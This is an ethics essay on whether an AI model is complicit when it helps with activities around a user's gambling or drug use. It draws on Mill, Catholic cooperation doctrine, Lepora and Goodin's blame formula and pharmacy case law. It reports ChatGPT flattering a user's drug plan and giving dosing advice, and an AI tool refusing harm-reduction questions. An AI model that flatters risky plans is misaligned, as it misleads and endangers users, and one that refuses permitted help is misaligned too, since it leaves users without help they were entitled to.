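Part of the difference is probably snobbery. People admire mountaineers, but hardly anyone admires a woman who spends Friday night on a betting site. Feinberg's test rules out that kind of ranking, because it concerns how someone chose and not how worthwhile the thing chosen is. The packing list also differs from the playlist in a way unrelated to status, since it makes the climb safer. But the music for the climber's drive doesn't make the climb safer, and nobody would withhold that either.

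Dana's missed rent is a better reason for treating her differently, because it is some evidence that she no longer controls her spending. But the evidence is weak, since a mountaineer might also miss his rent to pay for an expedition. If the assistant would still help him pack, it is hard to see why it should refuse to help Dana with her playlist.

### A refusal is not a prohibition

This argument has a gap, because Mill and Feinberg were writing about force, mainly by the state. An assistant that declines to make a playlist hasn't forced Dana to do anything, and she can make her own in ten minutes. Mill thought people were free to avoid someone whose conduct they disliked, and a friend who won't come along on Fridays doesn't violate Dana's liberty.

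Defenders of the request-by-request view have two replies. One is that scale matters. If a friend declines to help, Dana can ask another, but when a developer trains a model to decline, it refuses everyone who uses it. People who rely on an assistant for most of their daily arrangements may find it inconvenient to go elsewhere. This is a fair point about a general policy of refusal, though it would be an exaggeration to call refusing to make a playlist oppression.

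The better reply is that refusal usually achieves nothing. A soft paternalist interferes to prevent a harm that the person has not really chosen, but withholding music does not prevent the gambling. Dana will presumably gamble without it, a little annoyed and with less reason to tell the assistant about her rent. So even if her gambling were wholly involuntary, someone who favors refusal would still have to show that the playlist contributes to the harm.

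Mill's views on advice are also relevant to an assistant that goes beyond filling requests. He thought people should generally be free to advise others to do anything permissible. He was less certain about advisers who make a living by promoting something harmful. For example, he wrote that people must be free to gamble, but he hesitated over whether they should be free to keep a gambling-house. This concern is close to Lauria's test of a stake in the venture. Under both, an indifferent supplier is easier to defend than an enthusiastic one with something to gain.

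### When a choice is not voluntary enough

People with addictions still make choices. They plan ahead and respond to prices, and many eventually stop. But they also carry on when they sincerely want to stop. A 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug and wishes the craving didn't move him to act. An instruction to respect that man's choice doesn't help an assistant unless it specifies which choice. If Dana had written on Monday that she wanted to give up her Fridays, and on Thursday asked for a calendar block to protect them, the assistant could reasonably ask which decision she wanted it to follow. But she hasn't said that she wants to give them up, and the assistant shouldn't assume that she does.

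Youth is a simpler case in principle, because Mill confined his argument to adults, and a defender of the request-by-request view can accept that a fourteen-year-old who gambles is owed more protection. In practice, an assistant often doesn't know a user's age, and the legal age of adulthood is a crude measure of competence. Nelson was 18 when he asked his first reported drug question, so he was already legally a competent adult.

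Intoxication passes, so delay is a remedy that does little harm. If Dana plans while sober to finish at eleven, then gets drunk and at eleven asks to move the finish to four in the morning, an assistant that suggests keeping the earlier plan is siding with the decision she considered more carefully. Feinberg allowed this kind of temporary interference. Postponing a playlist would make less sense, since she would no longer want it once sober.

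Mania is the hardest case for the view. In a manic episode, a person has abnormally high energy, may sleep very little, and can feel certain that every venture will succeed. For example, a man might ask for a driving route across the country, starting tonight, then for a packing list and some loud music. In the same conversation, he says that he hasn't slept for four days, has resigned from his job, and is taking his savings to a casino because he can't lose. Each request on its own could have come from an excited tourist. He isn't reluctant or confused, and he would say that this is exactly what he wants.

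The two arguments for the view diverge here. The argument from choice applies only if the user's choice is voluntary enough, and the evidence for that is in the surrounding conversation rather than in the request for a packing list. An assistant that judges each request by itself therefore cannot tell when this argument no longer justifies helping.

The sensible way to repair this view is to let the assistant consider the context of a request, but only to look for signs that the person is a child, heavily intoxicated, seriously ill or acting against a wish they have stated. It should not look for reasons to disapprove of how an adult spends their free time. The assistant would then not interfere with the mountaineer, but it would slow down the man with the savings. This gives up the strictest form of the view, in which only the request counts, but keeps what made the view attractive.

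### Is a service that remembers still a shop?

In *Taamneh*, the justices protected companies that kept their distance from users. The platforms transmitted most posts without inspecting them, and the justices noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged any special treatment or "words of encouragement" for ISIS. An assistant's relationship with its user is not naturally described as "arm's length", because the assistant has to process every message to answer it and writes a new reply for each user. With memory on, it may also draw on what the user told it months ago.

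The same opinion discusses Linda Hamilton, whose help was far from arm's length. She lived for five years with Bernard Welch, a burglar. She kept the books for his "business", took customers' cheques in her own name and falsified her tax returns at his direction. She was never present at a burglary. When Welch killed a man whose house he was robbing, an appeals court held her liable as well. In *Taamneh* the U.S. Supreme Court explained that her help had been so "intentional and systematic" that she had assisted every burglary he committed. Among other factors, the appeals court had weighed how long the help lasted, the helper's relation to the wrongdoer and whether she was present.

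Bookkeeping is peripheral to burglary, so Hamilton's case shows that enough peripheral help can make the helper culpable. But her false tax returns were wrong in themselves, and she shared in the proceeds of the burglaries. An assistant that makes one playlist has almost nothing in common with her. An assistant has rather more in common with her if it has helped the same person for eighteen months, responds to him throughout a ten-hour drug session and praises his plan for the next one, although there are no proceeds for its developer to share.

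That doesn't mean memory makes the difference. A village grocer may know for thirty years that a customer drinks too much. He may be a better neighbour if he says something, but nobody thinks he has to stop selling the man tonic water. Under *Lauria*, knowledge is likewise necessary for guilt but usually not enough. The grocer would be open to criticism if he used what he knew to sell more, by putting the tonic next to the gin whenever he saw the man coming. So the shop comparison still holds for an assistant that remembers Dana's Fridays, but not for one that brings them up on Thursday and asks whether she'd like the lights done again.

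### The price of suspicion

An assistant that watches for signs of a problem will often suspect people who don't have one. Suppose a million adults mention a regular gambling night, and 5% of them have lost control of their gambling. If the assistant correctly recognises 90% of those people and wrongly suspects 10% of the others, it will be right about 45,000 of the people it suspects and wrong about 95,000. About two in three of the users it treats as problem gamblers will not be. Better detection would improve the ratio, but the problem is hard to avoid when most people who mention an activity are managing it well enough.

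The figures are a strong argument against refusing but a rather weak one against asking a question. A brief question about the rent takes an untroubled user a few seconds to answer, while a refusal denies her what she asked for and shows her that a machine has formed a view of her character.

People also learn to say less when an assistant treats them with suspicion. If Dana mentions the rent and the assistant refuses to make the playlist, she will probably ask again in a new chat and leave the rent out. The assistant will then know less about her when she asks something that matters more. This is a guess about behaviour, but a plausible one, since Nelson closed the tab after his first refusal.

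A developer that wanted its assistant to judge every playlist against a user's history would also need to keep records on gamblers, drinkers and people who skip meals, most of whom have done nothing illegal. Lauria kept a similar file on customers he knew or suspected to be prostitutes, for his own convenience and that of the police. Even cutting off actual lawbreakers has caused legal trouble. In 1966 the California Supreme Court struck down, on constitutional grounds, the state's existing rule for disconnecting telephones that customers used for illegal purposes. Although a private developer's decision about a playlist raises no such constitutional question, it would be odd to show Dana less consideration than a suspected bookmaker.

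### Dana's four requests

The assistant should make the playlist and design the lighting. Both have obvious innocent uses, and nothing Dana has said suggests that she is too young, drunk or ill to make these choices for herself.

The assistant should also put the weekly block in her calendar, although a critic would object to this request first. Setting aside an evening for a legal pastime is her decision. The assistant may ask when she wants the block to end, as it would have to for any appointment. Helping with the Saturday routine is even easier to justify, as long as the routine remains a plan for sleep, food and fresh air.

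The assistant should also place the food order. The order is timed only to suit the gambling, but the meal has a purpose beyond it, and some people have food delivered to their desks for worse reasons.

Mill expected people to warn one another, so an assistant that meets all four requests can still say, once, that missing the rent sounds stressful and offer to help her sort it out. It should not make the playlist conditional on her answer. It also should not congratulate her on the plan, suggest extra touches for the session, or ask on Sunday how it went and whether to book the next one. If she writes back drunk at three in the morning, wanting the calendar block extended until noon, it can suggest that she decide after some sleep.

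## The view that helping around an activity is taking part in it

Catholic moral theologians worked out the most detailed version of the complicity view, and their usual example of a helper was a servant. A servant is more like an AI assistant than a sugar wholesaler is, because he does whatever the household needs, knows his master's habits and seldom supplies anything dangerous.

### The servant and the ladder

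On 2 March 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned sixty-five propositions in moral theology for their laxity, according to New Advent. Proposition 51 concerned a servant who lets his master climb on his shoulders to get through a window and violate a virgin, and who often helps by carrying a ladder or opening a gate. Under the proposition, he committed no mortal sin, the gravest kind, if he acted from fear of notable harm, such as ill treatment, dismissal or even angry looks. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, points out that this servant doesn't necessarily want the young woman to be violated. The pope refused to excuse him even though he helped only out of fear.

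Carrying a ladder is an ordinary chore that the servant would also do for a master who wanted to clean the gutters. So it can be seriously wrong to give help that would be harmless in other circumstances.

Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian priest, wrote the definitions of cooperation that later theologians used. Cooperation is formal when it contributes to the wrongdoer's bad will, and formal cooperation is always a sin. Cooperation is material when it contributes only to the bad action, which the helper does not intend. Material cooperation is permissible if the helper's act is good or indifferent in itself and he has a just reason for it. The reason must be stronger when the other person's sin is graver or the help is closer to it.

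F. E. Klueg's encyclopedia entry *Sin, Cooperation in* explains how theologians classify help by its closeness to a sin. Immediate cooperation means sharing in the sinful act itself, while mediate cooperation means helping through some other act. Mediate cooperation is proximate if it is closely connected with the sin, like an anaesthetist's work in an operation the Church forbids, and remote if the connection is looser, like the work of the nurse who prepared the instruments. Klueg classes selling whiskey to a man who means to get drunk as material cooperation, since whiskey has other uses. But someone who fetches a ladder at a burglar's request cooperates formally, because in that situation the help serves only the burglary.

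Dana's assistant never handles the bets, so its cooperation is mediate, or indirect. Helping with a playlist is about as remote as help can be, while reserving every Friday evening is somewhat closer to the betting.

### Whose intention counts

Theologians disagree about what makes cooperation formal. Grisez holds in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* that the helper must share some bad intention with the wrongdoer. He imagines two police officers keeping anti-abortion campaigners away from a clinic. One has invested in the clinic and wants the abortions to go ahead, while the other opposes abortion but is afraid of losing her job. Both do the same work, but only the investor cooperates formally. On this reading, an assistant that has no wish for Dana to gamble cooperates materially at most, and the remaining question is whether it has a good enough reason to help.

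Flannery reads Alphonsus more strictly. He thinks a wrongdoer's will includes everything that gets its meaning from what the wrongdoer intends, even the instruments laid out in order on the tray. On this view, a medical student who opposes abortion but hands over those instruments to pass an internship is therefore cooperating formally. A hospital receptionist who keeps visitors out of the room, as he would during any procedure, may be cooperating only materially, because his work makes sense whatever is happening inside.

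Making a list of cheerful songs is like the receptionist's work. A list made for Dana's session, with the tempo rising towards midnight and a consoling song for after a loss, is harder to compare to it. Assistants usually tailor what they make to the user, so on Flannery's reading, more of their help would be wrong than of the help a shop gives.

But this reading is hard to apply consistently. Alphonsus held that a servant may never carry love letters to his master's mistress, even in grave fear, and that bringing a prostitute small gifts of food is intrinsically evil because the gifts foster the affair. Elsewhere he called holding a ladder for a thief "truly indifferent", since it could be right or wrong depending on its end. Flannery concedes that someone could say the same of delivering the gifts. Alphonsus couldn't sort such cases consistently after decades of hearing confessions, so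 a developer's rule for playlists is unlikely to do better. Grisez's reading is easier to use, because it leaves most peripheral help in the material category and judges it mainly by the reason for giving it.

### A good enough reason

Grisez thinks no one can avoid material cooperation altogether, since grocers cooperate with gluttons and letter carriers with readers of pornography. He thinks a helper should instead consider how grave the wrong is, how likely the bad effects are, whether he could achieve his own purpose another way, and whether withholding help would prevent anything. Klueg adds that help is easier to justify when the wrongdoer could readily get it elsewhere. These considerations all favour helping with Dana's playlist, which she could easily make herself.

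But Grisez also lists effects that are easy to miss when looking at a single act. Repeated help becomes a habit, and working alongside a wrongdoer creates bonds that lead to more help. In one of his examples, a secretary types letters she knows contain lies. Wanting to advance in her job, she starts suggesting small changes that make the lies more credible, and at that point her cooperation is formal. Help from respectable people also reassures the wrongdoer. Continued cooperation makes a bad situation "workable", so it usually lasts longer.

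Grisez's best example of peripheral help is the marriage of Tim and Wendy. Tim drinks too much, mistreats Wendy and neglects their children. Wendy wants him to stop, but she also does some of his duties for him, makes excuses and covers up. Grisez says this facilitates Tim's growing dependence on alcohol, even though none of it involves giving him a drink. He allows that her help may be justified for a time, though while it lasts she can't work effectively with Tim on the trouble in the marriage.

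An AI assistant differs from Wendy in its reasons for helping. In the theologians' examples, helpers usually have something of their own at stake, such as a wage, a family to support or a fear of violence. An assistant has no wages to lose, so a defence of its help must rest on what the user gets from it. The developer may lose a customer if Dana is annoyed, but that reason is uncomfortably close to avoiding the master's angry looks. Still, remote help with a modest wrong needs only a modest reason, and Dana's wish for music may be enough.

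### Taking part without making a difference

A secular version of the view starts from groups. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), describes two partners who plan a bank robbery. One recruits a driver, who knows he is taking part in a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the buyer's police record but didn't. A guard dies during the robbery. Kutz asks which of these people a prosecutor means by "they" in "they committed bank robbery".

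Kutz's answer depends on participatory intention, the intention to do one's own part in something that people do together. If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese, each of us is shopping for a picnic that neither purchase would provide on its own. Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". By this test, the driver takes part in the robbery but the dealer seems not to, though he is guilty of carelessness.

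Kutz wanted to explain responsibility for large harms in which each person's share is negligible. He argued that if people answer only for the effects they produce, no individual is responsible for such harms. His approach also fits a familiar case in which five men fire at an innocent prisoner and, unknown to anybody, one rifle holds a blank. Most people think the man who fired the blank shares in the killing. A critic can reply that this man is to blame for trying to kill the prisoner, which doesn't require a theory of groups.

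Helpers tend to describe their own part narrowly. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer discusses Kutz's example of Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings. Her laboratory receives Defense Department money and works on technology that will probably end up in weapons, but Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks she can't sincerely maintain this, because her activity makes no sense apart from the larger project. Pauer-Studer replies that some people can, because they are good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether Miriam's account of her role is coherent given the rules and aims of the practice she works in, whether or not it troubles Miriam.

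Her version is more useful for an assistant because it can be applied without inspecting the assistant's mind, and it helps make sense of the idea of a pattern. "I only choose the music" is a coherent account of a music service, but less so of an assistant that has also reserved the evening, timed the meal and planned the recovery, because only Dana's Friday session connects those four jobs.

However, this does not show that there is a group. Dana gambles alone, and someone who helps with things around her gambling does not obviously share her purpose. A human friend could do all four things while hoping that she soon loses interest in gambling.

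### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin require much less for complicity than Kutz does. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they hold that a helper who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit even if he neither shares the wrongdoer's purpose nor joins in.

They pair this low threshold with the claim that complicity is sometimes the right choice. According to a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the book grew out of a question a young soldier asked Lepora after a medical talk in a war-torn country. He asked whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Her answer could protect the women from disease without preventing any attacks, and she later wondered whether it had made her complicit.

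To decide how much blame a helper deserves, Lepora and Goodin consider four factors:

- Badness (BF) is how bad the main wrong is.
- Responsibility (RF) depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, that he was contributing and that the activity was wrong.
- Contribution (CF) covers how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the helper shaped the plan or merely followed it.
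- Shared purpose (SP) is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula that combines them, in which CB stands for the blame that complicity earns:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

Because responsibility multiplies both terms, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame. A helper with no shared purpose can still be to blame because of the first term.

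How bad an act is, in the sense used here, doesn't depend on whether the person who does it has an excuse. If Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening Jim's wife, Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam deserves more blame. So if Dana gambles under a compulsion that makes her less blameworthy, the compulsion doesn't excuse her helper.

The table applies the formula to Dana's case, with a human secretary in place of the assistant so that the helper is clearly someone who can be responsible. The values are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only their relative sizes are meaningful. The example assumes for the moment that gambling away the rent is a wrong. The secretary acts freely and knows about the missed rent, but isn't sure that gambling caused it.

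| Help (invented values) | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playlist | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Weekly calendar block | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Playlist with cheering on | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.172 |

The calendar block scores six times as much as the playlist because it repeats every week. Its contribution is still fairly low, since she can delete it in seconds.

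Surprisingly, the third row shows that a little enthusiasm makes the playlist more than twice as blameworthy as the calendar block, although the enthusiastic secretary has done nothing else for Dana. This happens because the formula does not multiply shared purpose by badness, so sharing the purpose of a petty wrong adds as much as sharing the purpose of an atrocity, which can't be right. If the second term also included badness, the cheerful playlist would score 0.060, slightly below the block. Approval would still account for four-fifths of that score, so the secretary's tone matters more than her choice of songs under either version.

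### Aid that fed the killers

Lepora and Goodin test their approach on the refugee camps that formed around Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. More than two million people fled the country, and the forces that had carried out the killing went with them. These forces took over leadership of the camps, diverted aid, trained recruits and sheltered behind civilians. Aid organisations knew, or should have known, that their food and medicine would strengthen these men. They could keep providing aid, which would also help the killers, or leave and abandon people in desperate need.

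Lepora and Goodin conclude that the organisations were complicit but that some were still right to help, as when cholera struck the 850,000 refugees at Goma in July 1994. They think organisations should have refused in other cases, because strengthening the militias did more harm than the aid did good. They also single out decisions about how to deliver the aid. The camps mixed fighters with civilians from the start, and when the UN refugee agency asked for lists of people entitled to food, militia leaders compiled them.

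Dana's Fridays are far less serious, but the example shows that a helper worried about complicity can sometimes change the form of the help instead of withdrawing it. A different list would have fed the same refugees and left less for the militias. Similarly, a calendar block that ends at eleven gives Dana her evening but leaves her less time to lose money.

### Whom does Dana wrong?

All of this assumes that the person being helped is doing something wrong, and Dana may not be. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in their précis *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a contribution to "a wrong committed by someone else". The victim in Proposition 51 was a young woman, whereas Dana's gambling mostly harms Dana, who chose it. If the badness is zero, both terms of the formula disappear, the second because there is no wrongful purpose to share.

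Catholic theologians don't face this difficulty, since they regard drunkenness, gluttony and suicide as sins whether or not they affect anyone else. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Accomplice* (1907) gives the example of a shopkeeper who sells a revolver, in an ordinary transaction, to a customer who then kills himself with it. It classes the sale as material cooperation. Anyone who believes people have moral duties to themselves can reason the same way. But it would be presumptuous for a developer to apply that belief to everyone who uses its assistant.

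Mill hesitated over gambling-houses because of the same problem. Closing them would involve "the moral anomaly of punishing the accessary" while the gambler had to go free.

Laws on suicide suggest that the anomaly of condemning a helper but not the person he helps may be tolerable. The Suicide Act 1961 decriminalised suicide in England and Wales but made it an offence to assist one, with a maximum sentence of fourteen years in prison. The original heading of the section that created this offence included the phrase "complicity in another's suicide".

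The reasons for punishing assisted suicide apply to few other activities, though. Death is irreversible, and a person close to suicide may be ill or under pressure from relatives, so the law protects that person from the helper. It treats helping as a separate wrong, so "complicity" is a slightly misleading word for it. Countries also disagree about when to punish it. Switzerland punishes assistance only when the motive is selfish, and in 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a ban on organised assistance. Even where assisting suicide is a crime, nobody prosecutes a friend for driving someone to a casino. The comparison with suicide has some force for a person who is fasting to the point of collapse, but very little for Dana.

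A better reply is that the helper may owe the user a duty of care. Lepora and Goodin describe a swimmer drowning at a crowded beach. Every competent swimmer who stands by may be to blame, but the lifeguard is more to blame because rescuing people is her job. If an assistant has a comparable duty to its users, it can wrong Dana by helping her carelessly, even though she wrongs nobody by gambling.

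Whether it has one probably depends on what it has taken on. A program that converts a list of songs into a playlist takes on very little. ChatGPT took on a great deal when it wrote Sam Nelson a dosing plan and kept talking with him through ten hours of intoxication. A general assistant that knows about Dana's rent falls between the two, and it seems reasonable to expect it to at least ask a question.

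I would not call this complicity, however. If the objection rests on the helper's own duty of care, what matters is whether the help is good for Dana, and its connection with her gambling matters only as evidence about that. A duty of care can also require help, as when a lifeguard must rescue a reckless swimmer even if doing so might encourage recklessness.

Complicity in the ordinary sense applies again if other people depend on Dana. Mill thought it was not tyranny to force a man to support his children if he neglected them through idleness. If Dana had a young son and gambled away the money for his food, her gambling would wrong him, and anyone who knowingly helped it along would contribute to that wrong. Even without a son, her missed rent costs her landlord money, but few people think that everyone who serves a debtor is an accomplice to the debt.

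Even if a child is involved, the help has to contribute to the neglect. The playlist hardly does, but the calendar block might if the boy needs her at home on Friday evening. The clearest case would be a request to write the boy's father a false story about where the money went, which is the kind of help Wendy gives Tim. Dana hasn't mentioned a child, and the assistant has no reason to assume she has one, but it could ask whether anyone else relies on the rent money.

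### The model or its maker

If someone is complicit, it may not be the assistant. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, a helper who doesn't act voluntarily, or who couldn't know what it is contributing to, has no responsibility and therefore no blame. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model knows or chooses anything in the sense required. If it doesn't, then under this formula it can't be blamed for anything it writes.

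The developer can't use that excuse, because it decided how to train the model and what the model would remember. It has probably never heard of Dana, but it can easily find out that some of its users gamble more than they can afford, and Lepora and Goodin take into account what a helper could and should have known. It therefore makes more sense to blame the decision to build an assistant that praises whatever its users plan than to blame any one playlist. An effect too small to notice in one conversation may also be considerable across a million, which is the sort of harm Kutz had in mind.

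Individual employees are harder to judge. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that the modules go into land mines as well as household goods. Kutz considers the engineer complicit because he keeps working for the company. By this standard, nearly everyone who works for the maker of a general-purpose assistant would be complicit in nearly everything its users do.

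Pauer-Studer's test draws finer distinctions. If a betting site's assistant offers mood lighting, a designer there who says that she only works on the lighting has a weak defence, because the lighting is meant to keep customers playing longer. A designer at the company that built the general model can describe her work coherently without mentioning gambling. So most of the blame should fall on the business that used peripheral help to keep customers at the screen.

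The theory can still be useful for deciding how a model should behave. Grisez wrote his account for a person deciding what to do, and he warned that an outside judge needs a different account. A developer can train a model to act as a conscientious helper would, whether or not anybody could sensibly blame the model for failing.

### Approval that changes nothing

Suppose an assistant tells Dana that her Friday plan sounds perfect, and she would have done the same without hearing it. The Catechism of the Catholic Church, quoted in Cor ad Cor's *Formal and Material Cooperation in Evil*, includes "praising, or approving" among the ways people become responsible for the sins of others. According to Grisez, medieval writers put flattery on a similar list, though their aim was to decide who owed compensation for an injustice.

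Lepora and Goodin disagree, because in their view an act that could never affect the wrong is not complicity, though it may be blameworthy for some other reason. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, also requires a contributing action. Kutz doesn't require the action to make a difference, but he does require the person to take part, and a spectator who claps doesn't. Lepora and Goodin's formula is slightly misleading here, because a helper who contributed nothing can still get a positive score from shared purpose. One has to establish that the help could have contributed something before using the formula.

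I think these writers are right that ineffective praise is not complicity but is often wrong anyway. One reason is that praise can be false. When ChatGPT told Nelson "You're doing this right" about his plan to take more of a drug, he was not doing it right, and the statement would have been just as false if he had ignored it. ChatGPT also had no way to predict whether he would ignore it, so his ignoring it would not have done much to excuse the praise.

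It is less clear that help without praise expresses approval, a concern that also appears in OpenAI's published rules as "implicit endorsement". A waiter who brings a customer a third bottle usually isn't expressing approval of his drinking. Help conveys approval mainly when the helper is known to be selective, so an assistant that will make a playlist for anyone conveys almost no approval by making one for Dana. It conveys more if it offers a second playlist for the following week without being asked.

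### What the view implies for Dana

Suppose first that Dana does wrong by gambling when she can't pay her rent. Providing the playlist and the lighting scheme is then remote material cooperation. She could easily replace them, and her wish for a pleasant evening is a sufficient reason to provide them. The Saturday routine may make her Friday nights a little easier to manage, but she needs sleep and food whatever she did the night before.

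The other two requests are more doubtful. A defender of the complicity view could reserve this Friday but not every Friday, so Dana still has to decide each week. He could order dinner for seven o'clock but decline to time it around the betting.

As far as the assistant knows, however, Dana is harming mainly herself. In that case there is no wrong for the assistant to be complicit in, so the charge of complicity gives it no reason to refuse any of the four requests. The assistant should still ask whether she is keeping up with the rent and whether anyone else depends on it, and it should not praise what she is doing. If Dana answers that her son has been going without meals, the assistant should decline the weekly block and the timed delivery, tell her why, and offer to help her find food for him that day.

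## The view that surrounding help can keep people safer

Harm reduction is a public health approach that tries to make a risky activity less dangerous without requiring anyone to give it up. Needle exchanges are the standard example. *What Is Harm Reduction?*, by IAPAC, an association of HIV care providers, lists the movement's principles. They include measuring success by well-being, "not necessarily cessation of all drug use", and offering help without judgement or coercion.

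On this view, the important question is whether Dana is safer with her assistant's help than without it, given what she is likely to do anyway, and it hardly matters whether the assistant is an accomplice.

Much of what harm-reduction workers recommend to people who use drugs is peripheral help, such as a calm room, a sober companion, water, rest, a long gap before the next occasion and a plan for emergencies. Arranging these takes no knowledge of pharmacology. In the San Francisco AIDS Foundation's *Why won't AI give safer use tips for GHB?* (2026), a substance use counsellor tells readers to take the drug only with trusted friends, to watch anyone who becomes drowsy and to call emergency services if a person doesn't respond. The counsellor had first asked an AI tool, which refused to answer. An assistant that refused everything connected with a drug session would also refuse to help a user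 find a friend to sit with them.

### Set and setting

Timothy Leary and other psychedelic researchers in the 1960s noticed that the same dose of a drug could leave one person serene and another terrified. They attributed much of the difference to "set", the person's mood and expectations, and "setting", the physical and social surroundings.

The psychiatrist Norman Zinberg applied the idea to other drugs, including heroin, in *Drug, Set, and Setting* (1984). He interviewed people who had used drugs for years without losing control and found that they followed informal rules about when, where and with whom to use them. Some used only on weekends. A regular slot in the calendar can therefore limit drug use, although it encourages more use in someone who would otherwise use less often.

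A playlist can also be a safety measure in some circumstances. *Human Hallucinogen Research* (Johnson, Richards and Griffiths, 2008) gives safety guidelines for scientists who administer hallucinogens to volunteers. It recommends a comfortable room that doesn't look like a laboratory, two people to watch over the session, and music.

Researchers screen their volunteers, know what they have given them and stay in the room, but Sam Nelson got the music without any of these safeguards. A good setting can also make panic and accidents less likely, but it doesn't help a person whose breathing is failing unless a companion notices in time. If an assistant can improve only one thing about the surroundings, it should therefore prioritize having someone there with the user.

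### What the services do

At a drug-checking service, a person hands over a small sample, a technician analyses it, and a staff member explains what it contains. The person often learns that the drug isn't what the dealer said it was. The staff member can also ask what the person intends to do, and for some visitors this is their only conversation about drugs with anyone in health care.

Peer-support workers mostly keep people company. They answer telephone lines or run quiet spaces at festivals, where they sit with someone who is frightened, offer water and fetch a medic if necessary. In Virdi's *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose*, the harm-reduction educator Phoenix Mohawk Kellye says that workers cannot safely give dosing advice and that their job is not to talk people out of taking drugs. The San Francisco counsellor is less strict and does discuss amounts. But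 ChatGPT readily gave Nelson the kind of advice that Kellye would withhold, and it offered little of the human company that Kellye thinks saves lives.

A chatbot can be closer to these services than ChatGPT was. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes Drugbot, which the British charity Cranstoun developed with a digital health company. Drugbot avoids questions about buying or making drugs and does not recommend medication on its own. When a user mentions signs of overdose risk, a wound or a first injection, it directs them to people who can help. Its developers first limited access to professionals, then released a public version in December 2023 and revised it using anonymous feedback.

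### Pharmacists as a model

One legal argument for the harm-reduction view compares chatbots to pharmacists, who supply dangerous drugs to people they can't supervise. Courts have had to decide what pharmacists owe those people beyond dispensing the correct drug.

In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), Judge Kelly considered a pharmacy's appeal against a verdict that held it jointly liable with a doctor. Patricia Riff's prescription specified how often to use a headache medicine but not when to stop, and she used far too much. The Pennsylvania court upheld the verdict, reasoning that everyone on a health-care team must be "to a limited extent, his brother's keeper."

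In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2002), pharmacy staff filled Heidi Happel's prescription for a painkiller that people with an aspirin allergy must not take, although she had told them about her allergy on about six visits. She went into anaphylactic shock. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn her or her doctor, because it already had the information and a telephone call would have been enough.

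Wal-Mart objected that pharmacies would stop asking about allergies if the answers created legal duties. The judges replied that customers who answer rely on the pharmacy to act on what they say, and that the pharmacy could have no other reason for asking. This reasoning applies only partly to an assistant's memory, because a developer has other reasons for storing what users say, such as matching their taste in music. Still, a user who has told an assistant about his drug problem could reasonably expect it to remember this when he asks about a sedative.

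In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (Justice Cowin, 2002), the pharmacy gave Robert Cottam a short list of an antidepressant's side effects. The list omitted the one he then suffered, which needed treatment within about six hours. He waited roughly thirty and was permanently injured. The Massachusetts court held that a pharmacy need not list every side effect, but that it takes on a duty to provide a complete list if it gives a customer one that could reasonably be taken as complete. A jury had put 51% of the blame on the pharmacy and awarded Cottam $357,000.

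*Cottam* applies well to ChatGPT's last reply to Nelson. By naming an amount straight after the warning, ChatGPT suggested that the amount already took the danger into account. A partial warning like this may be worse than a refusal.

But these duties are narrower than the comparison with pharmacists suggests. Cowin noted that the overwhelming majority of jurisdictions impose no general duty on pharmacies to warn of side effects, and the court adopted that rule for Massachusetts in the same opinion. The legal scholar Karwaki (2021) likewise finds that most courts, with limited exceptions, recognise no duty to warn. Under these cases, a court may impose a duty when a pharmacist knows of a specific danger to a specific customer or has led the customer to rely on the pharmacist. These conditions fit ChatGPT's position on Nelson's last night better than they fit pharmacy in general.

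### Refills that come too fast

The case that bears most directly on peripheral help is a lawsuit against a Hooks pharmacy in South Bend, Indiana. Patrick McLaughlin, a lumberjack with a bad back, became addicted to a prescription painkiller, which he was collecting from the pharmacy in 1988. He once used a 188-day supply in 62 days, and in one month he or his wife came to the shop every two or three days. His doctor eventually noticed and stopped prescribing, and soon afterwards McLaughlin came close to suicide. The couple sued the pharmacy for not having stopped supplying him earlier.

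Each of those refills was valid on its own, just as each of Dana's requests is harmless on its own. Justice Sullivan (1994), in *Hooks SuperX, Inc. v. McLaughlin*, held that if a customer is refilling a dangerous drug unreasonably fast, the pharmacist must stop until the doctor gives explicit directions, even if each refill is valid. The Indiana Supreme Court refused to end the case before trial, with one of its five justices dissenting, but it did not find that Hooks had been negligent.

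The ruling is attractive because it requires so little of the pharmacist. She doesn't have to investigate anyone, because the customer's history with the shop is on her screen whenever she fills a prescription. She doesn't have to treat every early refill as a sign of addiction, since the customer may be recovering from surgery or about to travel. Sullivan added that pharmacists are not insurers against addiction and that customers remain responsible for their own safety. The remedy is to pause the supply of one drug, and she can still sell the customer everything else.

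Indiana judges later cited *Hooks* in a 2011 appeal, reported by Indiana Courts, for the principle that the relationship between pharmacist and customer can create a duty of care. A couple had sued CVS over a medicine it had dispensed, and their case relied partly on the prescription history the pharmacy already had.

An assistant that remembers Dana's Friday requests is like the pharmacist with the screen. It can see that she has asked for help with gambling four weeks in a row and has mentioned missing the rent, without searching her bank statements or watching other users. So an assistant could have a duty to notice a pattern like this without being obliged to search for one.

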